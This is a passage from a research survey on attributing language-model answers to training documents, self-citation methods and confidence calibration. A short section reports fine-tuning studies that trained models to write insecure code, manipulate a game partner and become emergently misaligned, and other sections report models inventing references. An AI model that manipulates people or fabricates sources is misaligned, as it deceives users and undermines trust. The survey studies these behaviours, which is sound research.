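For facts that appear in C4 between 100 and 1,000 times, nearly 40% of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. About another 40% didn't state it but matched at least part of one of the two names in it. Across all facts, 62% of the passages contained at least part of the answer, which suggests that many of them made the model more likely to give that answer in general. For example, training on many passages that mention "New York" makes a model more likely to give it as the answer to any question about a city.

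Individual results suggest other kinds of influence. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a political scientist who writes about Ethiopia. The model may have guessed from the name that the man was Ethiopian and then chosen the capital. For the fact that Disneyland is named after Walt Disney, the top passage was about Gerlaw City, which is named after Robert Gerlaw. This passage is unrelated to Disney but shows how places get their names, much as the quiz in the Moon example taught a model to give exact figures. For the native language of the poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which is good evidence, though not proof, that he spoke Dutch.

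Some results were noise. The top passage for the founding of Cadillac in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics. Long or repetitive passages also sometimes ranked too high, because many weak similarities can add up to a large score.

The most frequent facts, which appear at least 10,000 times, had fewer supporting passages among the top ten. Chang and colleagues suspect that the model learns such facts early, after which further statements of them produce almost no gradient. Faulty questions, such as one asking which country "City" is in, also contributed.

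Chang and colleagues also traced the 1,592 model answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, TrackStar found a passage that supported the answer, and many of these answers turned out to be right. For instance, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor, while the dataset listed him as a comedian. But the model was often guessing from incomplete information. Most of the passages behind wrong answers matched the question only partly or not at all, so a developer tracing an error may find no false document to delete.

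TrackStar's support score rose as model size increased from 154 million to 8 billion parameters, and it also rose with more training. Chang and colleagues conclude that more capable models rely more on text that states the fact. Even in the largest model, though, the most influential documents were often not the ones that stated the fact. The trend may continue in today's much larger models, but the experiment didn't include them.

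### Tests on invented or altered facts

When many training documents could be the source of a real fact, nobody knows for certain which of them the model learned it from. Several newer benchmarks avoid this problem by training a model on facts that cannot have been in its earlier training data.

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (*DATE-LM*, 2025) argue that earlier tests favored keyword search because the labeled documents shared so many words with the questions. They replaced names in the supporting documents with related but wrong ones, such as Microsoft with Google, and trained models on the altered text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the keyword search method BM25 ranked 31% of the supporting documents in its top 50, while a method that scales gradients to the same length and compares them ranked 63% there.

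The paper's conclusion that attribution methods "consistently" beat the simpler baselines is too strong. An unscaled gradient comparison found only 23% on the same model, less than BM25. One of the paper's baselines, which compares the model's internal activations, tied with the best gradient method at 63%. The alterations also remove the evidence BM25 depends on, so the test shows that keyword search fails when the wording differs, but not that it is poor at finding real facts on the web.

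In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) wrote 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist and continued pretraining nine open models on them. They then asked each model about the articles, either directly or in disguised forms, such as a role-play or a question buried in irrelevant text. The task was to find the source article among candidates that included "anti-documents", which had the same topic and style but lacked the facts that answer the question.

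The best of 11 text-search methods put a correct source in its top ten for 37.3% of the answers on average. A ranking model that the researchers trained on other articles from the same collection reached 52.2%. It reached 77.2% for direct questions but only 17.7% for indirect ones. The comparison did not include BM25 or any influence method, so it doesn't show which of those is better. The researchers state that a high rank is evidence of support, not a definitive causal claim. The benchmark counts anti-documents as wrong results, but the models apparently trained on them too, so one could have influenced an answer.

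Yu and colleagues, whose change to the loss function greatly improved influence estimates, made a benchmark called CATT to find out why the usual methods fail. In one task, they taught a model new functions that each return a constant value, and in the other, rules for sorting everyday objects at a depot. They could then vary one property of the training data at a time, such as the number of documents per fact.

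TRAK and EK-FAC did much worse when there were many documents for each function. With one document per function, TRAK ranked the right document first about 90% of the time. With 50 per function, fewer than 10% of the right documents made its top 50. EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. BM25 did well throughout because the functions had unique names that were easy to match.

### How a long document hides the fact

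Yu and colleagues attribute these failures to dilution. The evidence for a fact is usually in a few tokens, but the standard methods average over the whole document. The usual loss, cross-entropy, makes this worse because its gradient is scaled by 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability, so the tokens that the model has learned best contribute almost nothing.

Two imaginary documents of 150 tokens each show how the two effects combine. In document A, the model gives a probability of 0.99 to the one token that states the fact. That token has a score of 30 before multiplication by the factor, and every other token has a score of 0. Document B doesn't state the fact, but each of its tokens has a score of 0.4 and a probability of 0.5. The last column gives the share of the right documents that a simple gradient comparison found in the hardest version of the function task.

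| Scoring | Document A | Document B | Right documents found by Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, all tokens | 0.002 | 0.2 | 1% |
| Cross-entropy, top ten tokens | 0.03 | 0.2 | 30% |
| Log-odds, all tokens | 0.2 | 0.4 | 35% |
| Log-odds, top ten tokens | 3.0 | 0.4 | 100% |

Document A ranks first only when the method both removes the factor and ignores the irrelevant tokens. In a real example from the sorting task, a document that stated the right rule ranked 1,499th out of 1,500 under cross-entropy, which gave the most weight to the names of the objects. Log-odds shifted the weight to the words for where the objects should go, and the document rose to 12th.

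Together, the two changes raised the average share of right documents found across all versions of the benchmark. The gain was smallest for TrackStar, at 35 percentage points, and largest for the simple gradient comparison, at 72. The TrackStar figure is hard to interpret because the version of TrackStar tested lacked both the optimizer correction and the query gradients in *R*.

Yu and colleagues used FTRACE for their retraining tests on real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its factual accuracy fell. The drop was 8% with TRAK's original ranking and 40% with log-odds. For EK-FAC, both changes together increased the drop from 30% to 46%. Restricting the score to ten tokens changed the drop by at most six points in either direction, so it may help only when a document states the fact in very few words.

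### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Good results on invented facts are weak evidence that a method will work on a full pretraining corpus. The main CATT experiments used at most 5,000 documents, including distractors, while C4 has 365 million passages. TRAK's collapse on the full set of Wikipedia sentences shows how much corpus size can matter. A fine-tuned model has also only just learned the facts, while a pretrained one may have learned them hundreds of billions of tokens before the end of training. *DataDignity* comes closer to pretraining because it trains its models on whole articles instead of short examples, but the articles still come at the end of training.

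When Chang and colleagues developed TrackStar, they also tried alternatives to the usual loss, but the usual loss worked best. Yu and colleagues got better results with log-odds. This may be partly because they applied log-odds to each token separately, whereas TRAK, which also starts from log-odds, makes its correction once per example. Until someone tests the per-token version on a large pretraining corpus, it is unclear whether the gain carries over.

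A more basic problem with these benchmarks is that they use invented facts, which a model can rarely learn from documents that don't state them. A model can guess from his name that a man called Alemayehu died in Addis Ababa, but it can't guess the output of a function that researchers have just made up. The benchmarks therefore treat the documents that state a fact as the cause of the model's answer, which is reasonable for arbitrary facts but not for many real ones.

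The assumption can fail even on invented facts. Each distractor in CATT has the same form as a test question and ends with the right answer, but is about a different function. Training on it could well make the model more likely to give that answer to the test question. A method that ranks the distractor highly might therefore be estimating influence correctly, but the benchmark would count the ranking as an error. The retraining test on FTRACE avoids this problem because it measures how retraining changes the model's answers.

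### Searching for exact matches

Another approach is to search the training data for the model's own words instead of estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this within a few seconds for OLMo, a family of open models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The system searches 4.6 trillion tokens in 3.2 billion documents, according to HKUST Library's guide, *Look Inside an LLM with OLMoTrace*.

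This speed depends on an index called a suffix array. To build one, a program lists every position in the text and sorts the positions alphabetically by the text that follows. For "the moon orbits the earth", the sorted list is:

1. earth
2. moon orbits the earth
3. orbits the earth
4. the earth
5. the moon orbits the earth

All occurrences of a phrase are now next to each other in the list, with "the" at positions 4 and 5. To look up a phrase, the program compares it with the middle entry, discards the half that can't contain it, and repeats, so searching 4.6 trillion positions takes only about 42 comparisons.

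OLMoTrace uses this index to find the longest stretches of the model's answer that appear word for word in the training data. A stretch can't begin or end in the middle of a word, contain a full stop or line break except at its end, or lie inside a longer match. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, calls these "maximal matching spans".

Most of the matches are common phrases that don't help identify the source, so the system multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps only the matches with the lowest products, which are the longest and most unusual. It retrieves up to ten documents for each, merges matches that overlap, and ranks the documents by relevance. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) identifies the ranking formula as BM25. The user sees the matching text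 highlighted in the answer, with darker shades for more relevant documents.

A match proves that the words were in the training data, but not that the document supports the answer or caused the model to give it. In an interview for The AI Economy's *Meet OLMoTrace*, Jiacheng Liu of Ai2 described the results as "associations", some of which may deserve a closer look. When the interviewer asked about Microsoft's 50th anniversary, one highlighted phrase in the answer led to a document about the Soviet Union. A long, unusual passage that appears in only one document is much better evidence that the document was the source, but it still doesn't show what the model would have written without that document.

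The search also misses anything the model has reworded. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking* tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. It did well on fragments of seven tokens, which often contain no renamed variable. On fragments longer than 15 tokens, its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points below a rival method's, because each new name breaks the match into short pieces that many documents share. A fact stated in different words would cause the same problem.

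### Searching for similar text

Retrieval by similarity can find such rewordings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) presents Steerling-8B, Guide Labs' model that can link any part of its output to the input, its training data and concepts that people can understand. The researchers labelled more than a trillion tokens of text with some 33,000 concepts and trained the model to base its predictions partly on them. A user can see which concepts contributed to an answer, retrieve similar training data, and strengthen or weaken a concept to change the model's behaviour.

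The linked concepts are part of the calculation that produces the answer, so changing one directly affects the output. The training documents are linked by their similarity to the answer, which is at best a proxy for influence. Two documents on the same subject may be equally similar to the answer even if only one of them changed the model, and the passage about Gerlaw City might not resemble an answer about Disneyland at all.

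Searching for training documents by comparing internal activations has given mixed results on ordinary models. It worked as well as the best gradient method in Jiao and colleagues' tests on Llama-3.1-8B, but did badly in every version of CATT. It might work better on Steerling-8B, because the developers trained that model's internal representations to correspond to concepts. Showing that the retrieved documents influenced the answer would still require removing them and retraining the model.

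### Which models can be traced

Influence estimates need a model's parameters and its training text, whereas BM25 and OLMoTrace need the text but not the parameters. Ai2 publishes both for its OLMo models, and The Decoder reports that OLMoTrace works with several versions of OLMo. EleutherAI's Pythia models, which are older and smaller, also come with public training data.

The developers of Llama and Qwen don't release their pretraining data, so outsiders can trace only facts that they have added themselves. *DataDignity* and CATT did this with these models. For ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, outsiders could search a public collection such as C4 for text that matches an answer. A match might support the answer, but it wouldn't show that the text influenced it, because outsiders don't know whether the model trained on that text.

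A company could offer exact matching without releasing its model, because the search doesn't use the model's parameters. But it would have to show users passages from its training data, and the search would cover only the data the company had chosen to index.

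## Can a model name the training documents it learned a fact from?

An ordinary language model usually can't say reliably where it learned a fact, though asking it would be the simplest way to trace the fact. Most training text has no stable label tied to the facts it contains. A web page, for example, may have no title or share its title with many others, so a model can learn the Moon's diameter from it without learning anything that identifies the page.

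Wikipedia is a partial exception, because its titles usually name the subject of the article. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4.1 to answer questions from memory and name its sources. On Wikipedia questions, 23% of its citations supported the claim. On questions about scientific papers, its answers scored 93 out of 100 for accuracy, but none of its citations named the right paper. GPT-4.1 also graded those answers, so the 93 may be too high.

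### References invented from memory

A model that can't identify its sources can still write what looks like a reference. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked six models for five existing titles on each of 200 computer science topics, then searched the web for each title. GPT-4 made up 46.8% of its titles, and GPT-3 made up 73.6%. Many of the made-up titles combined parts of real ones.

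Newer models still invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) tested ten models and found rates from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compared DeepSeek, Kimi and Qwen models from 2025 and 2026 without internet access. The newer models cited much more, so each response contained more invented references, although the invented share did not always rise. The paper suggests, but did not test, that training with search tools taught these models to cite routinely, even when they have no tool to find real sources.

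Asking the same model about its references again exposes some of the invented ones. Agrawal and colleagues asked directly, ten times, whether a paper existed and counted the "yes" answers. They also asked indirectly, by requesting the paper's authors in three separate sessions and measuring how far the lists agreed. A model that has seen a real paper often enough should name the same authors each time, but for an invented paper it has to guess.

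When GPT-4 produced one real title and one invented one, the best direct question scored the real one higher about 89% of the time, and the indirect question did so about 88% of the time. The indirect question worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two kinds of question worked best for every model. Neither kind was effective on the smallest Llama 2 model. The indirect question also fails when an invented title suggests a likely author. GPT-4 made up *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as its authors all three times it was asked. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*.

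Agrawal and colleagues note that looking titles up in a publication index is more accurate. The model may be familiar with a real reference that passes the check but have learned the fact somewhere else.

### Attaching an identifier to each document

In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) gave every training document a unique identifier that the model could cite. They continued pretraining a small model, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters), on the labelled documents, then fine-tuned it to answer questions and give the identifier of a supporting document.

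The data were 100,000 artificial documents, each containing facts about two to four invented people. For example, a document about people called Brown, Goodwin, Austin and Johnston had the identifier "bro-goo-aus-joh". Each fact appeared in only one document. The fine-tuning questions covered half of the documents. The main test covered the other half, which the model had been trained on with their identifiers but not fine-tuned to cite. The model generated its answer first and then an identifier, which a program restricted to those that existed.

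When the identifier appeared only once, at the beginning or end of a document, the model could hardly cite the test documents. Khalifa and colleagues think this is because the model learned to link the identifier to the whole document, whereas a question concerns a single fact. When the identifier was repeated after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and gave the right identifier for 47.3% of those, so it got both right about 42% of the time.

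These identifiers contain a hint, since the question usually includes a surname that also appears in the identifier. When the identifiers were random eight-digit numbers instead, the model still gave the right one for 39.8% of its correct answers, so the hint explains only a small part of the result.

Repeating the identifiers increased the amount of training text by about 80%. It also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text than any other placement did. Khalifa and colleagues measured this by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on Wikipedia articles. Perplexity also rose without identifiers, so some of the damage came from training on artificial biographies. Another method avoided the repetition by putting the identifier only at the end and training the model to recite the rest of the document before giving the identifier. This did less damage and still produced reasonable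 citations, but it made every answer longer.

The model also needed several versions of each document, which differed only in the order of their sentences. Copying facts into other, randomly chosen documents improved the model's answers but not its citations.

### Active Indexing

Huang and colleagues tested the idea on real text. Their corpus had about 392 million tokens from Wikipedia, other web pages, scientific papers and a set of invented articles. They used titles as identifiers and had a language model write new ones where titles were missing or duplicated. In a preliminary test, a small model trained on scientific papers picked the right identifier for 53.3% of them when the identifiers were titles, but only 2.0% when they were structured numbers.

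Passive Indexing, the simplest method, adds the title at the end of each stretch of text. It barely improved citations outside Wikipedia. Repeating the title after each fact had worked on the artificial biographies, but it barely improved these citations either. Real questions often paraphrase a fact or combine several, and the models had learned to produce the title mainly after the original wording.

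Active Indexing adds practice material written by other language models, in two directions:

- **From source to fact.** A question names a document and asks about something in it, such as how the series *Alias Smith and Jones* fits into the career described in "Jack Arnold (director)". The model learns to recall the document's contents from its title.
- **From fact to source.** A language model receives passages from two to four documents and writes a question that requires combining them, with an answer that names the source of each claim. The model learns to give the title after a fact in new wording.

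The extra material totaled 2.75 billion tokens, about seven times the original corpus. The table shows citation precision for Qwen-2.5-7B. For Wikipedia and web pages, precision is the share of citations that support the claim. For papers and invented articles, it is the share that match the document the question was written from. This second measure is stricter because other documents may also support the answer.

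| Training before fine-tuning | Wikipedia | Web pages | Scientific papers | Invented articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 5.9% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Passive Indexing | 24.1% | 8.9% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Source to fact only | 26.7% | 18.6% | 23.6% | 12.6% |
| Fact to source only | 31.4% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 21.6% |
| Both directions | 30.9% | 29.3% | 32.6% | 24.4% |

Practice from fact to source helped more, probably because it resembles the test. Adding practice from source to fact improved results further everywhere except on Wikipedia. But even the best model cited the wrong document about two-thirds of the time. In one case, it gave a fully correct answer about why online communities decline as they grow but repeatedly cited a page about the far right in Canada.

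Training on more text doesn't fully explain the improvement. On the invented articles, repeating the original documents more often did not help, and paraphrasing them without practice at citing helped less than Active Indexing. With extra repetition, a passively trained model named the title of 74.6% of the articles when shown the full text. Given only a question and its own answer, it named the right title 6.0% of the time. With Active Indexing, the figures were 95.2% and 54.2%.

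Precision on the invented articles was still rising when the practice material reached 16 times the size of the original text. With the smaller amount of practice material used in the table, precision also rose with model size, from 10.5% for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to 30.8% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Huang and colleagues did not test larger models or anything close to a full pretraining corpus, so it is unclear how far these gains would continue.

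Answering from memory is still much less accurate than retrieval with a good search method. The indexed 7-billion-parameter model answered 31.9% of the questions about the invented articles correctly without retrieval. A system that retrieved passages answered 62.2% correctly with a good search method, but only 19.8% when most of the passages came from a weaker keyword search. Models trained to combine memory with retrieved passages reached up to 36.1% with the weaker search. With the good search, the best of them reached 62.5%, almost no better than retrieval alone.

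### Does the right identifier show where the fact came from?

Huang and colleagues argue that an identifier produced by their method is evidence both that the document supports the answer and that the answer came from it. Their results establish only that the document supports the answer. Their scores, like those of Khalifa and colleagues, measure whether the cited document contains the fact, which is corroborative attribution, but not what the model would have answered without that document.

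A model could learn a fact from one text and learn which title to cite for it from another. Qwen had probably learned many of the Wikipedia facts before the researchers attached any titles to them. In Active Indexing, the practice questions also state the facts, so the model may have learned a fact more from those questions than from the document they name.

Huang and colleagues tested a simpler shortcut, in which the model picks the title closest in meaning to the answer. For each question about the invented articles, they ranked 6,822 titles by how close they were in meaning to the question and answer. In the hardest group, where the right title ranked 761st on average, 40.0% of the model's citations were still correct, compared with 55.9% in the easiest group. The model had therefore learned more than a resemblance between topic and title, but it could still have learned to pair a fact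 with a label without any information about which text taught it the fact.

The artificial biographies can't settle the question either, because each fact appeared in only one document. The document that supports an answer was therefore also the only one the model could have learned it from.

To separate the two explanations, researchers could put the same fact under different identifiers. Suppose documents A and B state an invented fact in identical words. Each appears once with its identifier, but A also appears 20 times without one. The researchers then retrain the model without A and, separately, without B. If the answer disappears only when they remove A, then only A was necessary for the answer, even though both documents support it. A model that can report where it learned the fact should name A, while a model that has only learned to pair facts with identifiers would probably name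 B about as often, because it saw each pairing once. Repeating the experiment with A and B swapped would rule out a bias toward one identifier.

Khalifa and colleagues came close to this by copying facts into other documents, which gave the same fact several identifiers. But their score didn't measure which copy the answer depended on. Retraining a model as small as TinyLlama would be affordable, and influence estimates could provide a less certain check on larger models.

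### What models can say about their training without naming documents

Some models can describe what fine-tuning taught them even if they can't identify any of the examples. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues called this behavioural self-awareness. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as choosing risky gambles, without ever describing the behaviour in words. The models trained on risky gambles could then state that they preferred risk.

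Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these experiments with a very small change to each model, a minimal LoRA adapter in a single layer. A model trained to take risks described itself correctly in all of its answers to questions such as "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?" A model trained to write insecure code described itself correctly in 85% of its answers. In the third experiment, the researchers trained models to manipulate the other player in a game into saying a particular word, and the models identified the word in 56% to 66% of their answers.

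Adding one fixed vector to the model's activations produced nearly the same self-descriptions as the fine-tuning. These descriptions may therefore come from a general shift towards risk, which affects both the model's choices and what it says about them, rather than from memory of particular examples. The vectors for risk and for insecure code had almost nothing in common, so Bozoukov and colleagues doubt that the models have a single, general sense of themselves.

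These descriptions can change when further training changes the model's behavior. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 first on data that made them behave badly and then on data that reversed the effect. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first stage than they did before it or after the second.

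For ordinary behaviour, however, models' self-descriptions appear to contain little information about the particular model. Blandfort and Pawar (*Strangers to Themselves*, 2026) asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine tests, such as whether they would give in to a user's objections. The predictions correlated at only 0.04 with what the models did. Showing the models the exact test items raised this to 0.24, but their predictions for "capable AI agents in general" matched their own behaviour about as well, at 0.28. The positive results above all come from models that researchers had just trained to behave in one unusual way, which may be much easier to describe than a model's ordinary behaviour.

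### The difficulty of guaranteeing credit

All of these methods try to make a model name its sources more often. Researchers have also studied whether a system could guarantee that it credits every source that matters. Livni and colleagues defined such a guarantee, called counterfactual credit attribution, in 2024. *Barriers to Counterfactual Credit Attribution for Autoregressive Models* (Cohen and Zhang, 2026) applies the definition to models that write one token at a time. Its results cover documents supplied when the model answers, such as a retrieval database, but not the model's training data.

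The system returns a text and a list of credited documents. Take a document *s* that the system credits only some of the time. Let *P* be the distribution of its outputs when it has *s* but doesn't credit it, and *Q* the distribution when *s* is missing altogether. The definition requires, for every set of outputs *E*,

*P*(*E*) ≤ e^ε *Q*(*E*) + δ and *Q*(*E*) ≤ e^ε *P*(*E*) + δ

When ε and δ are both zero, the two distributions must be identical, so if the system doesn't credit a document, its output should look as if the document had never been there. A system can satisfy the rule trivially by crediting every document every time. To be useful, it must also keep the list of credited documents short.

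Cohen and Zhang show that applying the rule to each token and crediting every document that any token needed can fail, even if every step satisfies the rule perfectly. Their counterexample has one document and two tokens, *a* and *b*. The first token is *a* 10% of the time and *b* 90% of the time, with or without the document.

After *a*, the model without the document always writes *b*. The model with the document writes *a* half the time, crediting the document, and *b* the other half, without credit. After *b*, both models always write *a*, and the model with the document credits the document. This credit is unnecessary because the document makes no difference there, but the rule allows it.

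| Text | With the document | Document credited? | Without the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| *aa* | 5% | Yes | 0% |
| *ab* | 5% | No | 10% |
| *ba* | 90% | Yes | 90% |

With the document, every uncredited text is *ab*. Without the document, only 10% of texts are *ab*, so the two distributions differ by a factor of ten. Replacing 10% with a smaller number can make this factor arbitrarily large.

Another approach is to add credits to an existing model without changing what it writes. Cohen and Zhang prove that, in the worst case, the number of queries this requires grows exponentially with the length of the output. In their proof, a document affects the model only after the model has written a secret string of zeros and ones. A program that can only query the model has to find that string by trial and error, and each extra digit doubles the number of possibilities, which reaches about a quadrillion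 for 50 digits.

The proof covers only the strict case in which δ is zero and the program can't look inside the model. The problem may be much easier for real models. The definition may also be flawed. Suppose a document halves the probability of one text that the model would otherwise write once in two quadrillion outputs. To keep the uncredited outputs in exactly the proportions they would have without the document, the system would have to credit the document at least half the time, even though its effect is far too small to notice. Cohen and Zhang acknowledge that this conflicts with their intuition about credit, and suggest that allowing a small positive δ might help.

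They leave the crediting of training documents for individual answers to future work, and expect it to be harder.

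## How well do a model's stated confidence and repeated answers predict whether it is right?

A reader who can't trace an answer to a source can still look for signs of uncertainty in the model's output. Researchers use three: the probabilities of the tokens the model wrote, the model's assessment of its own answer, and the agreement among several answers to the same question. In most tests up to 2026, agreement predicted mistakes best. Measuring it also takes the most computation, and it can't reveal a mistake that the model makes every time.

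### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, marks each one "90% sure" and gets 70 right. Its confidence is 20 points too high. Expected calibration error, or ECE, extends this comparison to models that use many levels of confidence. A program sorts the answers into bins, usually ten bins that each cover ten points of confidence, and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. It then averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

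ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *n*ₘ is the number of answers in bin *m* and *N* is the total number of answers.

The Brier score is calculated for each answer separately and then averaged. Each answer's score is (*c* − *o*)², where *c* is the confidence and *o* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a perfect score is 0. In the example, each right answer scores 0.01 and each wrong one scores 0.81, for an average of 0.25.

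AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures only the ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores 0.5 on average.

The table compares four imaginary models that each get 70 of 100 answers right.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
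|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for every answer | 20 points | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% for 60 answers (54 right), 40% for the other 40 (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 95% for the 70 right answers, 85% for the 30 wrong ones | 29 points | 0.22 | 1.00 |

The model that always reports 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for finding the 30 wrong answers. The other model is badly calibrated, but it reports 95% for every right answer and 85% for every wrong one. A developer who had marked some of its answers could learn to read "85%" as "wrong". This kind of correction can't help the first model, because it reports the same confidence for every answer.

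Even good scores on both calibration and ranking can mislead. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, simulated 100,000 questions of random difficulty, with ten answers each. One method based its confidence on each question's difficulty and ignored the answers, yet it had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83. A real method with similar scores may only be separating hard questions from easy ones.

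### Token probabilities

The probability of the answer itself is the signal that takes the least extra computation, because the model already calculates it as it writes. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens penalises long answers, so programs often average the logarithms of the probabilities instead. This works fairly well in practice, although Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) note in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that it has little theoretical justification. A model may also divide its probability among several wordings of one answer, which averaging doesn't correct.

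Multiple-choice questions avoid that problem because the answer is a single letter. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The average ECE was about 6 points for the versions that had only been pretrained and 22 points for the fine-tuned chat versions, even though the chat versions answered more questions correctly.

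*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in up to 20 open models. Many fine-tuned models put nearly all the probability on one answer letter, whether or not it was right. Models trained to reason at length varied by developer. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on one option early in their reasoning and gave it almost all the probability. The reasoning of Qwen3 and two smaller models derived from DeepSeek-R1 covered several options, and their probabilities remained more informative. The researchers suspect that differences in training explain this, but they had no access to the companies' training methods.

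ECE can hide this kind of collapse. A model that gives every answer 97% confidence has an ECE of only 2 points on an easy test where it gets 95% right, but 47 points on a hard test where it gets half right. Its confidence is equally uninformative on both tests, so Müller and colleagues recommend looking at the full spread of confidence values as well as the ECE.

### Asking the model for a verdict

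Another approach is to show the model its answer and ask whether it is correct. Kadavath and colleagues introduced a method of this kind, P(True), in 2022. The prompt contains a question, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False", and the confidence is the probability the model gives to "True". A fuller version of the prompt adds several other answers the model has produced and up to 20 solved examples.

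P(True) requires token probabilities, which some companies don't provide, but anyone can ask a chatbot to state its confidence as a percentage. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked this of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Across six sets of questions, the models reported an average confidence of 88% and got 79% right.

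The average hides large differences between tasks. Nearly all the models were underconfident on science trivia and on reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam. They were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam, where they got only 58.6% right. The logic puzzle result comes from just 86 puzzles, because the researchers removed any that at least one model failed to answer in a usable form.

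Psychologists have found the same pattern in people and call it the hard-easy effect. It appears whenever confidence responds less to difficulty than accuracy does. To measure it precisely, Michael and colleagues created LifeEval, a test made of questions whose difficulty they could calculate. The prompt gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and gives the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability.

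The models' average stated confidence rose with the margin of error allowed, but much less than the true probability did. For guesses within one year, they reported 34.2% confidence, but the true probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, they reported 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%.

The five models marketed as reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the six ordinary chat models. Their average confidence was 53.5%, against a true probability of 54.2%, while the chat models reported 66.5% against 52.8%. The correlation between confidence and true probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. But the reasoning models also tended to be larger, so reasoning may not be the whole explanation. The difficulty of a LifeEval question can also be judged from the prompt, whereas a misremembered date can't be detected that way, and the life tables may have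 been in the models' training data.

### Confidence in the model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that a model's confidence in an answer also depends on who appears to have given it. They placed the same answer in either the model's own turn or the user's message, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the average confidence was when the answer appeared to be the model's own.

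| Way of asking | Six open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 15.8 points | 7.6 points |
| A percentage | 18.1 points | 11.2 points |
| A phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 points | 22.2 points |

Models are known to agree with users too readily, which would have produced the opposite result. The extra confidence was also mostly unjustified. Only one of the four options in each MMLU question is right, so a model's confidence in the four should add up to 100%. For the open models, the total ranged from about 135% to 243% when the options came from the user, depending on how the researchers asked, and from about 198% to 315% when they appeared to come from the model.

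The researchers put all four options into the model's turn, one at a time, so the model would not have chosen most of the answers presented as its own. The experiment therefore shows the effect of the conversation format more clearly than it shows the model's confidence in answers it gave itself. The prompts asking for a percentage also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. But the same bias appeared on maths problems and on MMLU questions without listed options, where it ranged from 7.5 to 19.6 points on average. An easy way to reduce the bias may be to copy the answer into a new user message before asking the model to judge it.

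### Different wording and different answers

A good measure of confidence should change when the meaning changes but not when only the wording does. Xia and colleagues tested ten methods for this, including token probabilities, P(True) and stated percentages, on 11 models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4o.

Most methods passed the first part. For example, changing the instruction from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question" barely changed the confidence. For the second part, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and grouped them by meaning. They compared how much confidence varied between answers with different meanings with how much it varied between different wordings of the same answer. On science questions, the two differed by about 18 points for P(True), 17 for token probabilities and only 3 for stated percentages.

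A stated percentage therefore seems to reflect mainly the question, much like the simulated method that used only the question's difficulty. It may help a user decide which questions to check, but it helps little in choosing between two conflicting answers to the same question. Low sensitivity to the answer isn't always a fault, because two different answers can both be wrong and deserve the same low confidence. The measure Xia and colleagues used doesn't take correctness into account.

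### Agreement and semantic entropy

A model that is unsure of a fact often gives different answers when asked again. SelfCheckGPT (Manakul et al., 2023) measures confidence by how much sampled answers agree. It needs only the text of the answers, so it works with any chatbot. Agrawal and colleagues used the same idea to detect invented references, by asking the model three times who wrote each one.

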